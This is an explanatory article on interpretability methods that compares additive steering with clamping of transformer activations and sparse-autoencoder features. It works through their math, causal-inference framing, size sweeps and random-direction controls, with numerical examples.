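# Adding to hidden activations versus clamping them in causal tests of neural network features

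## Hidden activations, features and the two ways to edit them

A transformer language model predicts the next word of a text by computing a long series of intermediate numbers, called hidden activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer such networks, want to know what individual activations do. One way to find out is to change an activation partway through a run, let the rest of the computation proceed, and compare the output with that of an untouched run. A researcher can add something to the activation, which keeps the input's contribution, or clamp it, which means overwriting it with a chosen value. Both methods are widely used, often under overlapping names, and they sometimes lead to different conclusions about the same activation.

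### How a transformer computes

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. That vector starts a running sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the sum the residual stream: there is one vector at every token position, and each layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back. For one layer and one position,

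h_next = h + a + m

where h is the residual stream vector on entry, a is the output of the layer's attention heads and m is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). In small models h has hundreds of coordinates, in large ones tens of thousands.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a weight for its own position and each earlier one (the attention pattern), takes the weighted average of what it reads there, and adds a linear transformation of that average to the residual stream at its own position. Elhage and colleagues stress that which positions a head reads from and what information it moves are separable, since different weight matrices govern the two. An edit can therefore change the pattern, the content, or both. The MLP processes each position separately and contains most of the nonlinear computation outside attention. After the last layer, a linear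 map turns the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these into next-token probabilities.

The computation runs in one direction, so an edit at layer 10 and token 5 can change only later layers at token 5 and, through attention, later layers at later tokens. Because layers only add to the stream, a vector that an edit puts there stays until the end unless a later component writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads cancel earlier layers' output this way. Their account leaves out layer normalization, which real models use to rescale the stream vector before each layer reads it. The effect of an added vector on the next layer therefore depends partly on how large the rest of the stream is.

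### Features as directions and as dictionary units

The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get the same model. Interpretability researchers mostly assume instead that a network represents a property of the text as a direction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) combines this assumption with superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has coordinates by using nearly perpendicular directions. A space of many dimensions has room for far more of these directions than it has dimensions, though the features then interfere with each other somewhat. If v is a vector of length one in a feature's direction, the dot product v·h gives the component of the activation h along that feature. A simple way to obtain a direction is to average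 the activations on texts with the property and subtract the average on texts without it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without anyone naming the properties in advance. It is a small network that researchers train on stored activations. Its encoder computes one number for each feature,

fᵢ(h) = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

where ReLU turns negative values into zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum:

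h = b + f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + … + error(h)

The decoder vector dᵢ is what feature i contributes when it is active. Training penalises both the error and the total activity, so only a few features are active at a time. Templeton and colleagues trained three such dictionaries, the largest with about 34 million features, on the middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance of the activations.

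That leaves up to a third of the variance in the error term. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction would discard this error and might disturb the model for reasons unrelated to the feature under study. Templeton and colleagues avoid the problem by changing one feature in the sum and leaving the error unchanged. The encoder vector eᵢ also differs from the decoder vector dᵢ, so the encoder's value for a feature is generally not the component of h along dᵢ.

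An SAE rewrites an activation at one place. A transcoder imitates a computation: it takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, again through a few active features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda describe it as a wider, sparsely active approximation of a densely active layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

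MLP output at layer ℓ ≈ sum over all layers k ≤ ℓ of D(k→ℓ) a(k)

Here a(k) lists the activations of the features that read at layer k, and the columns of D(k→ℓ) are their decoder vectors for layer ℓ. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) points out that transcoders confined to one layer tend to learn the same feature again at each layer, so one computation appears as several disconnected units. The cross-layer version avoids this by merging those units into a single feature. That feature then acts at many sites, and an edit to it has to account for all of them.

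These dictionaries are approximations, and not always close ones. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the result agreed with the original on the most likely next token in 50 percent of test prompts. They had excluded easy cases by keeping only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence. Even full agreement on outputs would not show that the two compute in the same way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a toy model of Boolean logic, with a known internal structure, in which the dictionary turned a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations and still matched the behaviour. The paper attributes this partly to the sparsity penalties used in training. This mismatch is a good reason to use the dictionary to identify candidates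 for editing, but to make the edits in the original model.

### What a causal test consists of

A feature can track a property perfectly without affecting what the model does. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) makes this point about linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on hidden activations. A probe can detect information in a layer without showing whether or how the model uses it.

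Templeton and colleagues studied one feature both by observing when it was active and by editing it. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, on similar bugs in C and Scheme and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. These observations show only that the feature correlates with errors in code. The team then clamped the feature to three times its maximum activation on a program without a bug, and the model produced an error message. When they clamped it to minus five times its maximum on a program with a bug, the model gave the output that the program would have produced without the bug. If neither edit had changed the output, the evidence would show that the feature reliably detects bugs, but not that it affects what the model writes.

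How strongly a feature activates is a poor guide to whether it plays such a role. On only two prompts, Templeton and colleagues compared each feature's activation with how much the output changed when they ablated the feature, that is, switched it off. The correlation was 0.12. Attribution, a gradient-based estimate of the feature's effect, had a correlation of about 0.81 with the change in output.

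Every test of this kind needs a baseline run, an edited run, a site (the layer, token position and component of the edit) and an outcome measure. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give a simple example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" as the baseline. The researcher then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the output of one MLP with the saved value from the Louvre prompt, and measures how the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" change. Repeating this for every MLP shows which ones carry the difference between the two landmarks. It does not show which ones are sensitive to English, because both prompts are in English. Testing for that would require saved activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt.

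To measure the outcome, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference, here the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It also suits the architecture, because each component adds to the residual stream and so (layer normalization aside) adds its own share to the difference. Probabilities change less evenly. By their account, an increase of 2 in a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But a logit difference can also improve because an edit has lowered the wrong answer's logit, so it helps to check the two logits separately.

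The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole prediction instead of two tokens. It is the sum over the vocabulary of p log(p/q), where p is a token's baseline probability and q is its probability after the edit. It is zero only when the two predictions are identical, so any change makes it positive, even one unrelated to the question.

The measured outcome can also be an activation inside the network. Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completes with "DAG". They reversed the sign of the features for one word at a time and recorded the activation of later groups of features as a fraction of baseline. Edits to "Digital" and to "Analytics" both affected the features for saying "DA". Measuring only the final logits would have missed that intermediate step.

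### The two edits and their names

Write h for the activation at the site, v for a direction, and α and c for numbers that the researcher chooses. The additive perturbation is

h becomes h + αv

and clamping along a feature is

the component of h along v becomes c, and the rest of h stays.

A researcher can also clamp the entire vector, which leaves nothing of the original h at that site. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) uses the names "addition intervention" and "clamping intervention", but most of the literature does not, and the two operations have a dozen different names.

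| Name | Edit | What the researcher puts in |
|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | adds | the difference between activations on two contrasting prompts |
| Contrastive activation addition | adds | the mean of such differences over many pairs |
| Inference-time intervention | adds | a mean difference between true and false statements, in attention heads |
| Zero ablation | clamps | zero |
| Mean ablation | clamps | the mean over a dataset |
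| Patching, interchange intervention, resample ablation | clamps | the value from a run on another input |
| Freezing | clamps | the value from the unedited run |

The additive methods in the table, which *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) presents side by side, are all called activation steering. They differ in where the vector comes from and where it is added. Activation addition adds it at one token position, while contrastive activation addition adds it at every position as the model generates text. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) builds the vector from SAE decoder vectors and adds it to the hidden state, so dictionary features can be added as well as clamped.

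A method's name can be misleading about which edit it makes. Templeton and colleagues call their method feature steering and describe it as perturbing activations along feature directions, but it sets a feature's activity to a fixed value at every token, which is clamping. "Causal tracing" sometimes means patching in general and sometimes a particular version that adds random noise to the input, and Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the term. The sign reversal in the acronym experiment is also a clamp. It sets the feature to minus its activation in the baseline run, so the target depends on the prompt.

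Some experiments use both edits at one site. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) starts from a shuffled prompt and adds a function vector, a vector meant to induce a task, at one layer. In a separate run, it patches in the hidden vector that the correct prompt produced at the same layer. The patch tests whether the model's own activation is enough at that site to change the answer. Changing the answer by adding the function vector would not show this, because the sum of the old activation and the added vector may be a state that the correct prompt never produces.

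### Total and direct effects

Take three activations, or two activations and an outcome:

```
        B
      ↗   ↘
    A  ──→  C
```

A might be a feature in an early layer, B a later attention head, and C the logit difference. The total effect of an edit at A is the change in C when B can change in response. The direct effect is the change in C when the researcher freezes B at its baseline value, so that the edit can affect C only along the lower arrow.

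Heimersheim and Nanda describe two circuits that freezing component B can distinguish. In one, A influences C only through B. In the other, A influences C directly, while B takes A as input and strengthens or cancels the signal. Ordinary patching of one component at a time gives the same results for both. When B is frozen, A's effect on C disappears in the first circuit but remains in the second.

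Which effects count as direct depends on what the researcher freezes. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns at their baseline values, so their measurements include information that attention heads carry to later tokens but leave out any change in those patterns. Freezing is a form of clamping, so an experiment with an additive edit at A can contain clamps elsewhere.

The diagram omits one arrow, from the input to A. Adding keeps that arrow, so if an earlier edit or a different earlier token changes what arrives at A, the change still passes through, along with the added vector. Clamping removes the arrow for whatever part of A it overwrites. In a single run with one edited site, adding and clamping may give the same result, because the layers above receive only the edited vector. The distinction starts to matter when the researcher edits several layers, keeps editing while the model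 generates new tokens, or applies one setting to many prompts. How do later layers, later tokens and other edited sites depend on the edited activation, and when do those dependencies make adding and clamping give different results?

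## When adding and clamping are the same edit

Suppose a site holds the number a on some prompt, and a researcher clamps it to c. The researcher could instead have read off a in an untouched run and then added c − a. Because

a + (c − a) = c

the site ends up holding c either way. Later layers have no other record of the edit. Whatever else they read, such as the activations at other tokens, comes from parts of the network that neither edit has touched. The next layer therefore computes the same output in both runs, and so does every layer after it, at the edited token and at the later tokens that attend to it. The logits match too, apart from rounding error. None of this requires the network to be linear, and it holds for whole vectors as well as for single numbers.

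Patching can also be the same edit as adding. In Heimersheim and Nanda's Colosseum example, adding the MLP output's Louvre value minus its Colosseum value would give exactly the same run as patching in the Louvre value. On a third prompt, "Big Ben is in", the two edits differ. Patching still puts in the Louvre value, while adding the difference gives Big Ben's own activation plus a change measured on the other two landmarks. When researchers apply activation addition to new text, they also add a change measured on other prompts.

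### One setting applied to many prompts

Most experiments use one setting on many prompts. The activation on input x is written a(x), and the displacement is the edited activation minus the unedited one.

| Edit | Displacement on input x | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp to c | c − a(x) | c |
| Add α | α | a(x) + α |

Clamping sets a feature's activation a(x) to a fixed target, so the amount it adds depends on the input, whereas adding a fixed amount leaves the final activation dependent on the input. How much this difference matters depends on how widely a(x) varies compared with the size of the edit. If a(x) always lies between 0 and 1 and the target is 100, clamping adds between 99 and 100, and adding 99.5 everywhere would do almost the same thing. If the target is 0, clamping subtracts a(x), which no fixed addition can match across inputs.

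The edits also differ when a researcher applies them more than once. Adding 3 twice adds 6, but clamping to 5 twice leaves the value at 5. Order matters too, since adding 3 and then clamping to 5 gives 5, while the reverse order gives 8. A bug that runs the same edit twice will therefore double an addition without affecting a clamp. The residual stream carries an edit from each layer to the next, so additions at several layers can accumulate even when the code is correct.

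### Clamping along a direction

Researchers usually want to change one feature and leave the rest of the vector alone. Let u be a vector of length one in the feature's direction. Any activation h splits into a part along u and a remainder r perpendicular to it:

h = (u·h)u + r

Clamping the feature to c replaces the number u·h with c and keeps r. The result is cu + r, and since r = h − (u·h)u,

h becomes h + (c − u·h)u

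If u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0), the component of h along u is 0.6 × 5 = 3. To clamp it to 8, the researcher adds 5u = (3, 4), which gives (8, 4). The new component along u is 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 8. The component in the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) is −4 both before and after the edit.

The formula works only if u has length one. If u had length two, the dot product would move four times as far as intended, because the change is multiplied by u's length once when the edit adds u and again when the researcher takes the dot product with u.

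*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* starts from a vector v of any length and writes the clamp as

h becomes h + αv − u(u·h), where u = v/|v|

The last term removes h's component along the direction, and αv adds a new one. Since v = |v|u, this is the earlier formula with c = α|v|. If v has length 5 and α is 2, the new component is 10.

The paper's additive edit, h + αv, uses the same two settings but adds 10 to the existing component. The two edits give the same result when the activation has no component along v. If the component is already 10, clamping leaves it unchanged, while adding raises it to 20. At α = 0, the additive edit does nothing, while the clamp removes the component. Using the same α and v for both edits therefore does not make a matched comparison, even though the paper found "no essential difference" between the two as steering methods.

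Some edits clamp on one side only. The same paper describes RePS, a method for training steering vectors. RePS suppresses a concept by changing h to h − ReLU(u·h)u, which sets a positive component along u to zero and leaves a negative one unchanged. An average over prompts therefore mixes results from clamped and unedited activations.

### Clamping a dictionary feature

For an SAE feature, the researcher starts from the decomposition of h into a bias, a sum of features and an error. Changing one coefficient from f(h) to c, and keeping every other term, gives

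h becomes h + (c − f(h))d

where d is the feature's decoder vector. All the other terms cancel, including the reconstruction error, so the edit requires only the feature's own activation and its decoder vector. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of steering methods, write the clamp out in full: they change the coefficient, decode the whole set of features and add the error back. They set c to a steering factor times the feature's maximum activation. They also try a one-sided version, "minimum clamping", which raises the feature to c if it is below c and otherwise leaves it alone.

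When a feature is inactive, as most are on any given token, f(h) is zero and clamping the feature to c adds cd. Templeton and colleagues clamped a Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. The displacement was ten times the maximum on tokens where the feature was off and at least nine times the maximum where it was on, so adding a fixed vector would have been nearly the same edit. Switching a feature off differs from adding a fixed vector, because the displacement is −f(h)d, which is zero on every token where the feature was already inactive.

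These statements assume that f includes the encoder's bias and nonlinearity. Wu and colleagues' clamping equations use only the dot product with the encoder vector, although the encoder they define earlier also has a bias and nonlinearity. If an inactive feature has a dot product of −1, their equation adds (c + 1)d. The full encoder would return zero for that feature, so the edit would add cd.

Setting the coefficient to c does not guarantee that the encoder will return c if the researcher runs it again on the edited vector. With encoder vector e and bias b, the new activation is

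f(h + (c − f(h))d) = ReLU(e·h + b + (c − f(h))(e·d))

If the feature was active before the edit, e·h + b equals f(h). The encoder then returns a new positive target c only when e·d = 1, which training does not require.

Suppose d has length one, e·d is 0.8, the encoder gives f(h) = 2, and the component of h along d is 3. Clamping the feature to 5 adds (5 − 2)d = 3d. The coefficient is now 5, the component along d is 6, and the encoder returns 2 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.4. Clamping the component to 5 would add only 2d. The phrase "clamped to 5" in a paper could refer to either edit.

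A mismatch can also arise because the feature starts out inactive. If e·h + b is −1, clamping to 5 gives −1 + 5 × 0.8 = 3, because part of the added vector only raises the encoder's pre-activation to zero. The encoder can never return a negative target, since ReLU has no outputs below zero. The negative clamp on the code-error feature therefore put the model in a state that the encoder's output could not represent.

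Clamping an SAE feature a second time can therefore change the activation again. In the example where the encoder returns 4.4 after a clamp to 5, a second clamp would add another 0.6d, and the encoder would then return 4.88. A second clamp to the same value has no effect on a component along a unit direction, but it does change an SAE feature unless the encoder already returns the target.

Templeton and colleagues describe two imperfections that contribute to the mismatch. One is shrinkage, in which the sparsity penalty in training makes the SAE systematically underestimate active features. If the activation contains 10 units of a feature but the encoder outputs 8, the missing 2 units are in the error term. The clamp keeps that term, so clamping the feature to zero would subtract 8 units and leave 2.

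Features are also not exactly perpendicular. An edit along d changes another feature's pre-activation by (c − f(h)) times the dot product of that feature's encoder vector with d. A researcher who sets one coefficient may therefore find that several features have changed when the edited activation is re-encoded.

### Two inputs, two different answers

An example with two inputs is the simplest way to show the effect of a varying displacement. Suppose the activation a is 1 on the first input and 3 on the second. Clamping a to 5 raises it by 4 on the first input and by 2 on the second. The average increase is 3, the same as from adding 3 to a on both inputs. The table gives the change in the outcome under each method, for an outcome of 2a and for an outcome of a².

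| Outcome | Input | Before the edit | Change when clamping to 5 | Change when adding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | a = 1 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 2a | a = 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 2a | average | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| a² | a = 1 | 1 | 24 | 15 |
| a² | a = 3 | 9 | 16 | 27 |
| a² | average | 5 | 20 | 21 |

With the outcome 2a, adding and clamping have the same average effect, although their effects on individual inputs differ. With a², the average effects differ by 1, which is the variance of a, because both values of a lie 1 away from its mean of 2. More generally, suppose a has mean μ and the edits are matched by choosing α = c − μ. Clamping gives every input the outcome c². Adding changes the activation to c + (a − μ), and the average of its square is c² plus the variance of a. Both methods have the same baseline, so their average effects differ by exactly the variance.

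For other outcomes, adding gives the larger average effect if the outcome curves upward, and clamping does if it flattens out, as a probability does once an answer is already likely. A difference in average effect between the two methods may therefore reflect the spread of the unedited activations combined with the curvature of the outcome.

The averages can differ even when the outcome on each input is linear in a. Suppose an attention head carries the activation a to a later token with weight w, so that the outcome is wa, and the edit does not change w. Suppose also that w is 0.2 on the first input and 0.6 on the second. Clamping to 5 changes the outcome by 0.8 and 1.2, an average of 1. Adding 3 changes it by 0.6 and 1.8, an average of 1.2. The gap of 0.2 is the covariance of a and w. Clamping has the smaller average effect because it moves a less on the second input, where a was already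 high and the head attends more strongly. For the averages to agree, the outcome has to be linear in a and its slope has to be uncorrelated with a.

The individual effects can differ more seriously than the averages. Suppose the outcome is a² and the researcher wants to know on which input the feature matters more. Clamping has a larger effect on the first input (24 against 16), while adding has a larger effect on the second (27 against 15). Clamping brings both inputs to the same final outcome, so the one that started lower changes more. Adding raises a by the same amount on both inputs, and because a² gets steeper as a increases, the outcome changes more for the input that started higher.

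Dividing each effect by its displacement removes the conflict here. Clamping then gives 6 and 8 per unit, adding gives 5 and 9, and both rank the second input higher. With the outcome 2a, every effect is 2 per unit. The numbers for a² still differ because the two methods cover different stretches of the curve. Under clamping, the ratio is also undefined for an input already at the target. Recording each input's displacement is still worthwhile in any clamping experiment, because otherwise a reader cannot tell a sensitive prompt from one that received a large edit.

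### Hard and shift interventions

Researchers in causal inference drew this distinction before anyone edited a transformer. They describe a system as a set of variables, each with an equation that computes it from its direct causes. For a hidden activation, the equation is the earlier part of the network:

a = F(earlier activations)

Clamping to a constant replaces the equation a = F(earlier activations) with a = c. This is a hard intervention, written do(a = c) with Judea Pearl's do-operator. Adding changes the equation to a = F(earlier activations) + α. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) classes such a shift as a soft intervention, which changes how a variable depends on its causes without removing that dependence. It gives gene knockout as an example of a hard intervention and gene silencing as an example of a soft one.

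Eberhardt and Scheines (2007), in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, call the two kinds of intervention structural and parametric and illustrate them with income. A structural intervention assigns people an income, making it independent of their education and their parents' wealth, while a parametric one gives everyone an extra $10,000 a year and leaves those influences in place. Terminology varies as much in causal inference as it does in interpretability. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) also lists "surgical", "ideal" and "independent" as names for hard interventions, and "dependent" for soft ones.

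Eberhardt and Scheines value hard interventions partly because these interventions remove confounding. For example, social status affects both income and health, so the two correlate even where neither causes the other. Randomly assigning income breaks that correlation, but a raise doesn't because it adds to existing income. In a network, the prompt is the common cause, since it determines the activation being edited and also affects the outcome in other ways.

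Unlike a social scientist, an interpretability researcher can run the same prompt with and without the edit. Everything upstream of the edit site is identical in the two runs, so the difference in outcome is due to the edit, whether it was a clamp or an addition. Confounding returns if the researcher compares different prompts using only the edited runs. After an addition, prompts with a higher activation may also differ in other ways that affect the outcome.

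Eberhardt and Scheines use three variables to show a drawback of hard interventions. If A and B both cause C, an experiment that forces the value of C cannot detect their influence on it.

In the simplest case, clamping an activation at its baseline value and adding zero to it both leave the run unchanged. The two edits can differ if something upstream changes. Suppose the researcher also edits an earlier layer in a way that would raise the activation from 3 to 4. Adding zero lets the activation rise to 4 and pass the change on to later layers, while clamping holds it at 3.

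The same drawback appears in their count of the experiments needed to discover an unknown causal structure among N variables, assuming that there are no hidden common causes and that no two causal paths cancel. With one intervention per experiment, hard and soft interventions both need N − 1 experiments in the worst case. With simultaneous interventions on many variables, hard interventions need log₂(N) + 1 experiments, while soft ones need only one because they leave all the connections intact. However, the soft version relies on more statistical tests and larger samples.

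A transformer's wiring is already known, so researchers can't use these counts to decide how many runs to make. The reason behind the counts still applies: when two sites are clamped at once, the earlier one can't affect the later one. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), which models how loan applicants can improve their standing, calls the distinction between additive shifts and hard interventions "essential" for this reason. In its linear model, a single matrix predicts how additive shifts spread through all the variables, but hard interventions need a new matrix with the severed connections removed.

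Clamping is not always a hard intervention, because the target can depend on the input, as it did when Ameisen and colleagues reversed the signs of features. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) calls this kind of edit, which sets a variable to a function of other variables, a conditional intervention. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a formal theory of causal tests for interpretability, Geiger and colleagues define a more general category, the "interventional", which takes a variable's old mechanism and returns a new one. Their example negates the old mechanism's output. Adding α has the same form, because it changes that output by a fixed amount.

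A clamp is a hard intervention only on the quantity it sets. Clamping along u removes the influence of earlier layers on u·h, but the rest of the vector still responds to them. Clamping an SAE feature removes that influence less completely. The edit fixes the coefficient at c, but if d has length one, the component along d becomes d·h + c − f(h), which still varies with the input wherever f(h) differs from d·h. If an experiment depends on the feature no longer responding to earlier layers, the researcher should measure this component across prompts, because it can vary even when the coefficient is constant.

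## Testing a feature by adding: direction, size and response curve

To test a feature by adding, a researcher chooses a vector, adds it to the activation at several sizes, both positive and negative, and plots the outcome against the size. The researcher then repeats the runs with random vectors of the same sizes, because adding a large enough vector in almost any direction changes what a model writes.

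### Choosing the direction

One common choice of direction is a difference of means. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, built such a vector v for each of seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, by averaging h⁺ − h⁻ over many prompts. Here h⁺ is the activation at an answer that shows the behaviour and h⁻ the activation at an opposed answer to the same prompt. Adding v tests whether the difference between the two sets of activations is enough to shift the behaviour. That difference may include traits the researcher didn't intend, such as friendliness if the sycophantic answers are also friendlier.

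The result also depends on which activations go into the average. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, kept the additive edit the same and changed only the source of the vector. Across three models, steering succeeded 48 percent of the time when the vector came from the last token of prompts that asked for the behaviour, and 20 percent of the time when it came from an average over the tokens of answers that displayed the behaviour. If a mean difference has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model ignores the property, because the researcher may have computed the difference from the wrong tokens.

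For a dictionary feature, the direction added is usually the decoder vector d. Adding αd raises the feature's coefficient by α, so it tests how the feature's output affects the rest of the network.

The encoder vector e is the direction that the feature reads. For a given length, adding e raises the feature's own pre-activation more than adding any other vector would. But e also has to separate the feature from its neighbours, which makes it a poor stand-in for the feature's output. Suppose d = (1, 0) and a neighbouring feature has the decoder vector (0.6, 0.8). An encoder vector that responds to the first feature and ignores the second is e = (1, −0.75). Since

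(1, −0.75) = 1.5625 × (1, 0) − 0.9375 × (0.6, 0.8)

adding e amounts to adding about 1.56 of the feature and removing about 0.94 of its neighbour. Either part could cause a change in the output. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) measures how far apart the two vectors are by the cosine of the angle between e and d, and uses it as one predictor of unwanted effects.

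### Choosing the unit of size

A coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the activation. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) measured the average length of the residual stream vector at the layers they edited and found it was about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a vector of length 10 would therefore be an edit of 29 percent of the average length in the Llama model and less than 1 percent in the Qwen model.

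A researcher can correct for this by stating the size as a fraction s of the typical norm N at that layer, where u has length one:

h becomes h + sNu

If N is each token's own norm instead of an average, the displacement varies with the input, so the edit is no longer a fixed addition. Even an average depends on which tokens it includes. In the Qwen model, a coefficient of 1,000 was 63 percent of the norm on the prompt and 119 percent on the completion, where the norm was about 840.

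*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) shows how raw units can mislead. The team added concept vectors, such as one for Paris, to Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models seemed easier to steer when all models had the same raw coefficient, but the raw vectors ranged from 12 to 27 percent of the residual norm, with no clear relation to model size. When the team fixed this fraction and chose the layer and strength on held-out concepts, the effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95 percent interval from −0.11 to 0.73. Raw units were only part of the problem, because the apparent trend also disappeared when the team changed the outcome measure or stopped fixing the layer and strength by hand.

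For a dictionary feature, researchers can express the size of the edit as a multiple of the feature's maximum activation, which relates the edit to the feature's own range. But the maximum is a single extreme value and depends on which texts the researcher searched.

The size can also come from the natural difference between two runs. If the component along u is 2 on one prompt and 5 on another, the researcher adds 3u to the activation on the first. With a mean-difference vector, a coefficient of 1 adds the average difference between the two sets. Raj used coefficients from −2 to 2, after rescaling the vectors for the seven behaviours to a common length at each layer. This unit suits questions about changes that the model makes by itself, which are far smaller than the changes many steering vectors make.

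### Sweeping the size in both signs

Testing a single size gives only one point on the response curve, which is not enough to show its shape. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tests each decoder vector at 11 strengths from −200 to 200, including zero as the baseline. The response to negative strengths may not mirror the response to positive ones. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) tests a direction that separates calm from stormy passages, using eight sizes between 5 and 50 percent of the residual norm. Pushing a calm passage towards storm was easier than the reverse.

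Testing both signs also guards against errors in matching features to properties. A dictionary feature can point opposite to the property it is supposed to represent, and matching by the absolute value of the cosine hides this. In one check in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a push with the wrong sign moved the output into the range that a ReLU sets to zero. The measured effect was exactly 0.0, so the feature appeared to have no causal role.

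If the curve is close to a straight line, its slope summarizes it fairly well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) fits a line through the mean logit difference at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. It also counts the inputs whose logit difference moves in the wrong direction, since the average slope can be positive even when there are many of them.

Over a wider range of coefficients, the response often rises and then falls. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that the expression of a personality trait peaked at low to moderate coefficients, while coherence fell throughout. A researcher who tried only a large coefficient might conclude that the direction was only weakly related to the trait.

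A peak can also have other causes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a Qwen feature that was most active on text in which the model disclaims having feelings or opinions. On questions about its identity, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5 percent of unedited answers and in none at a coefficient of 1,000. At 500 it often wrote like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. For another feature, a similar curve came only from degraded text. The usual detectors, which look for loops and abnormal length, found no degeneration in some settings where lexical diversity had fallen to a third of its baseline, so measuring the response also requires reading samples across the range of coefficients.

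The coefficient at which a behaviour first appears depends on more than the feature's importance. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), features whose decoder vectors have many close neighbours reached a refusal threshold at smaller coefficients. The paper's explanation is that adding such a vector also adds to the neighbours, some of which promote the same behaviour.

Choosing the coefficient with the largest effect and reporting that effect on the same prompts would inflate the result. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) therefore picks the coefficient on one half of its questions and tests it on the other. Raj did the same and found little inflation, with an average gain of 0.125 on the prompts used for selection and 0.124 on new ones. Those gains were in the probability of one of two fixed answers, and they carried over unevenly to free text. On a scale from 0 to 4, sycophancy averaged 1.35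 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 with both negative and positive steering, which suggests that steering disrupted the model generally more than it controlled that behaviour.

### Random directions of equal length

The researcher builds the control by drawing every coordinate of a vector from a normal distribution, rescaling that vector to the length of the one under test, and adding it at the same site on the same prompts. Several random vectors make a better control than one. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five and subtracts their effects from the effect of the steering vector. Raj drew 20 random vectors for each of 109 settings, and their average effect was near zero.

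Adding a random vector can itself change the outcome. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction moved the outcome by −6.6 percentage points at one size and by −7.8 at twice that size. The direction under test still had a clear effect at the smaller size, +23.7 points relative to the random one and −17.8 with its sign reversed. Comparing only with the unedited model would not have separated this effect from the effect of adding a random vector.

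Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, point out two limits of this control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given vector. Among their 320 draws, the cosine with the steering vector had a standard deviation of only 0.014. A steering vector that outperforms these random vectors does more than an unrelated direction would, but a similar direction might do as well. Vectors of equal length can also disturb the model by different amounts, because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others.

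They therefore scaled the vectors so that each changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount, as measured by KL divergence. At this matched strength, a vector against sycophancy raised their logit contrast by 4.23 on average, while 95 percent of the random vectors raised it by less than 2.35. Subtracting the same vector lowered the contrast by 3.90.

Luo and colleagues also tried a control that keeps the original examples but reverses the signs of the differences h⁺ − h⁻ at random before averaging them. Four of the 320 resulting vectors had a larger effect than the original vector, but all four had cosines above 0.80 with it. A quarter of the 320 had cosines above 0.5. Because a control made this way can contain much of the original direction, a report of the experiment should include the control's cosines with that direction.

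Edits other than adding a fixed vector need the same control, matched for how far they move the activations. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) changed the singular values of the hidden-state matrix, which describe how strongly the tokens vary along its main directions. They compared this edit with random changes to the singular values that moved the matrix by the same fraction of its norm.

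### What the response measures

Let F(h) be the outcome that the rest of the network computes from the activation h. An additive test measures

F(h + αv) − F(h)

Adding a feature's direction to the hidden activations measures how the outcome responds to changes around the state that the input produced, not how much the feature contributed to the outcome on that input.

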